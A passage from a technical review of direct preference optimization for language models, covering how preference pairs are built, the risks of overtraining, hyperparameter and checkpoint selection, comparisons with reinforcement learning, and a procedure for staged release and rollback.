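The LLM-jp developers sampled four responses to each prompt from their own fine-tuned model and had a larger model score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They paired the best response with the worst if the best scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for a 32-billion-parameter one. They trained both models for two epochs, or about 1,200 and 1,100 updates respectively. The report's account of DPO includes no rule for choosing a checkpoint and no test of whether fewer pairs would have worked better.

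*Olmo 3* (2025), on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a different source of pairs, with most preferred responses coming from Qwen3 32B and most rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. This approach comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposed that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Fine-tuning the Olmo reasoning model directly on the Qwen3 32B responses made it worse, but using them as the preferred responses in pairs improved it. Adding a supervised loss on such responses could therefore harm the model.

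Contrast also mattered when a judge model chose the pairs. The table gives the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 51.9 |
| Judged responses, mostly from strong models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
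| Combined with the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs | 60.4 |

Tang and colleagues found no benefit from a larger quality gap by itself. The Olmo pairs may have helped partly because the two responses in each pair were less alike, which should reduce the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues observed.

High-contrast pairs can also teach a model to write longer answers, because stronger models tend to write more. In a fifth of the Olmo pairs, the preferred response was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens for chat data. The limit lowered scores on some mathematics benchmarks, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal tests. Reinforcement learning was also more stable and produced a better final model when it started from the length-controlled model.

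### When more training lowers scores

The Olmo team trained for one epoch and tuned the number of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then fell or stopped improving. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising when the other two began to drop. Because no single size was best for every task, the team compromised on 200,000 pairs for the reasoning models and 259,922 for the chat models, both larger than the sizes at which AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores peaked.

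These runs never repeated a pair, so memorizing repeated examples cannot explain the drop. This fits the early peaks in the Pythia runs. However, a larger dataset also means more updates, and the published curves plot scores against data size rather than KL divergence. They are good evidence for limiting the amount of training, but not for a particular limit on KL divergence.

Smaller projects risk degrading a model by training for too many epochs on too few pairs. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) used DPO to improve a classifier of polarizing text. With 260 pairs, the classifier scored 0.80 after two epochs and 0.65 after ten, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Outdated and unfiltered pairs also lowered scores. Changing β had little effect, with nine values between 0.1 and 0.5 giving scores from 0.807 to 0.814. The fine-tuned model scored 0.810, so at least one of the nine did not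 beat it, although the paper states that all did.

Extra preference pairs for the same prompts may add little. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), training on 325 pairs built from 65 prompts did not improve sonnet writing, while training on sets of 65 and 97 pairs improved it slightly. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but counting distinct prompts as well as pairs takes little effort.

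### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested many combinations of β and learning rate on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which means its responses would beat the worst setting's in about 84% of comparisons. DPO improved on the fine-tuned model by 176 points. If that is the gain from the best setting, the worst setting scored about 120 points below the fine-tuned model and would lose to it about two times out of three.

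Good settings did not transfer reliably to another model size or dataset. The best learning rate generally fell as models grew, but the ranking of settings could change sharply even between neighboring sizes. The ranking also depended on the goal. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but it did best on tests of knowledge and reasoning with a rate five times as high.

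Validation loss was a poor way to choose settings for chat. On a scale from 0 (the best setting) to 1 (the worst), the setting with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model it was the worst setting. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) still uses this practice. It selects the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss for its DPO baseline, and may therefore understate what DPO can do.

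Training loss can be misleading too. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) trains an agent to write research reports, using 8,000 preference pairs for one epoch at β = 0.1. The final loss was 0.024, which corresponds to a log-ratio margin of 37 if all pairs have the same margin. The preferred examples came from a human-curated collection and the rejected ones from the model itself, so the policy could have separated many pairs by style alone.

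The Olmo team chose checkpoints by benchmark scores, response length and informal "vibe tests", in which people try the model on a range of questions. Such tests can catch problems that benchmarks miss. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a third-party summary of a guide by the AI company Hugging Face, informal testing revealed that the training code was deleting custom system prompts.

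Developers can sometimes repair a lost skill without retraining. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that got worse at handling long texts during later training. The developers traced the decline mainly to an earlier stage that taught reasoning. The preference stage, which used a DPO variant called anchored preference optimization, could not correct it well because the training examples had at most 24,000 tokens. The developers averaged the weights of several preference-trained checkpoints, then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The merged model recovered the base model's long-text score.

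### DPO beside reinforcement learning

The LLM-jp developers finished training with DPO and used no reinforcement learning. The Olmo team ran DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning with checkable answers or a judge model. The table shows how the chat models' scores changed after each stage.

| Test | 7B, fine-tuned | 7B, DPO | 7B, final | 32B, fine-tuned | 32B, DPO | 32B, final |
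|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO greatly improved chat and mathematics but lowered the larger model's safety score by 3.2 points, and reinforcement learning restored less than half of that loss. In the reasoning models, DPO reduced scores on two instruction-following tests by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and reinforcement learning then raised them well above their starting values. A small loss during DPO may therefore be acceptable if a later stage trains the same skill, but the loss will remain if training stops after DPO.

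Others use DPO to avoid reinforcement learning. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web. After supervised training on 33,000 recorded searches, the agent made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst and kept about 21,000 pairs.

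DPO raised scores by 1.0 to 3.9 points on six benchmarks. The largest gain was on GAIA. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 103 questions, so that gain amounts to four more correct answers and could easily be chance. However, improvement on all six benchmarks makes a real effect more likely. Scores also rose on both benchmarks used to test the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

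These results do not show that DPO can fully replace reinforcement learning for agents. WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, scored higher on three of the six benchmarks. WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, gained 6.7 to 15.8 points from reinforcement learning on four benchmarks, but these gains are not directly comparable with DPO's because the models and data differ.

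Cost is a stronger argument for DPO, but the saving is smaller than the reported figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on search fees for 50 steps of GRPO and list the cost of their offline training as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to create the pairs. Creating 21,000 such pairs takes at least 21,000 attempts. At about 11 tool calls per attempt and $1 per 1,000 calls, the fees would be roughly $230 if every call were a search. However, developers can reuse the pairs, while each new online run needs new searches. Zhou and colleagues estimate that full online training of two other agents cost more than $2,900 and $4,300.

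### Hosted fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers run DPO on models whose weights remain private. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs. It varied β from 0.05 to 2, used a learning-rate multiplier of 1 and kept a checkpoint after each of three epochs. It reports the reciprocal of the service's β, so larger reported values mean stronger preference training.

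If a service provides checkpoints only after whole epochs, a customer could miss a peak in performance early in the first epoch. Submitting separate jobs that train on a quarter, half and all of the preference pairs would be a reasonable workaround. Customers who cannot get the probabilities needed to estimate KL divergence can still track win rates, response length and refusals.

### A procedure for training and release

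The following procedure is for a chat model with 150,000 preference pairs. Published evidence supports the general approach in the first five steps, but the numerical thresholds are based on engineering judgment.

1. Test the fine-tuned model on every measure that will later decide the release, and keep it as a candidate. Mahadik and colleagues' worst settings show that DPO can leave a model worse than before.

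2. Try four values of β with four learning rates on the actual model and data. Stop all 16 runs after 30% of training and continue only the best four. This costs as much as 7.6 full runs instead of 16. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings become useful after 20% to 30% of training. But in the Pythia runs, policies with a small β could peak at that point and then decline, so early scores are safer for discarding poor settings than for choosing the winner.

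3. Save a checkpoint every 5% of the epoch up to 30% and every 10% after that. The early peaks in the Pythia runs and in Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment justify frequent checkpoints near the start, though the exact spacing is a matter of judgment.

4. At each checkpoint, estimate the KL divergence and the win rate against the fine-tuned model. No published KL limit applies to all models and methods, so KL is most useful for diagnosis. If the win rate falls while KL rises, the policy has probably drifted too far. If both barely change, the learning rate may be too low.

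5. Check response length, formatting, refusals of both unsafe and harmless requests, and skills that the preference data do not cover. The evidence includes the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues observed and the lower safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. How large a drop to accept depends on the product.

6. Stop when the win rate has been below its best value at three checkpoints in a row. Choose the earliest checkpoint that is within one standard error of the best and passes the other checks. This exact rule is engineering judgment, but it uses the finding that quality changes little near its peak.

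The table shows the last three steps applied to selected checkpoints from an invented run, with win rates measured on 800 prompts. The fine-tuned model writes 200 tokens on average and refuses 95% of unsafe requests.

| Share of the epoch | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, in nats | 4 | 9 | 16 | 31 | 38 |
| Win rate | 57% | 62% | 63% | 60% | 58% |
| Average length, in tokens | 210 | 225 | 260 | 310 | 330 |
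| Unsafe requests refused | 95% | 95% | 93% | 88% | 86% |

Training stops at 60%. The win rate is highest at 30%, but its standard error is 1.7 points, so the rule selects the checkpoint at 20%. That model has drifted less, writes shorter answers and refuses as many unsafe requests as before DPO. The developers then test it again on new prompts and ask people to rate some of the responses.

Staged release and rollback come from ordinary engineering judgment rather than research on DPO. Developers first give the new model to a small, random share of users and compare it with the current one. If users complain about 2% of conversations with the current model, developers would need about 14,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%. They should stop the release for serious failures, such as a harmful answer to a request that the current model refused, without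 waiting for that many conversations.

The old model should stay ready to serve all users, and the developers should decide in advance which results will trigger a return to it. They also need to keep the data, settings and checkpoints from the training run so that, after a rollback, they can test whether an earlier checkpoint avoids the problem before they train again.
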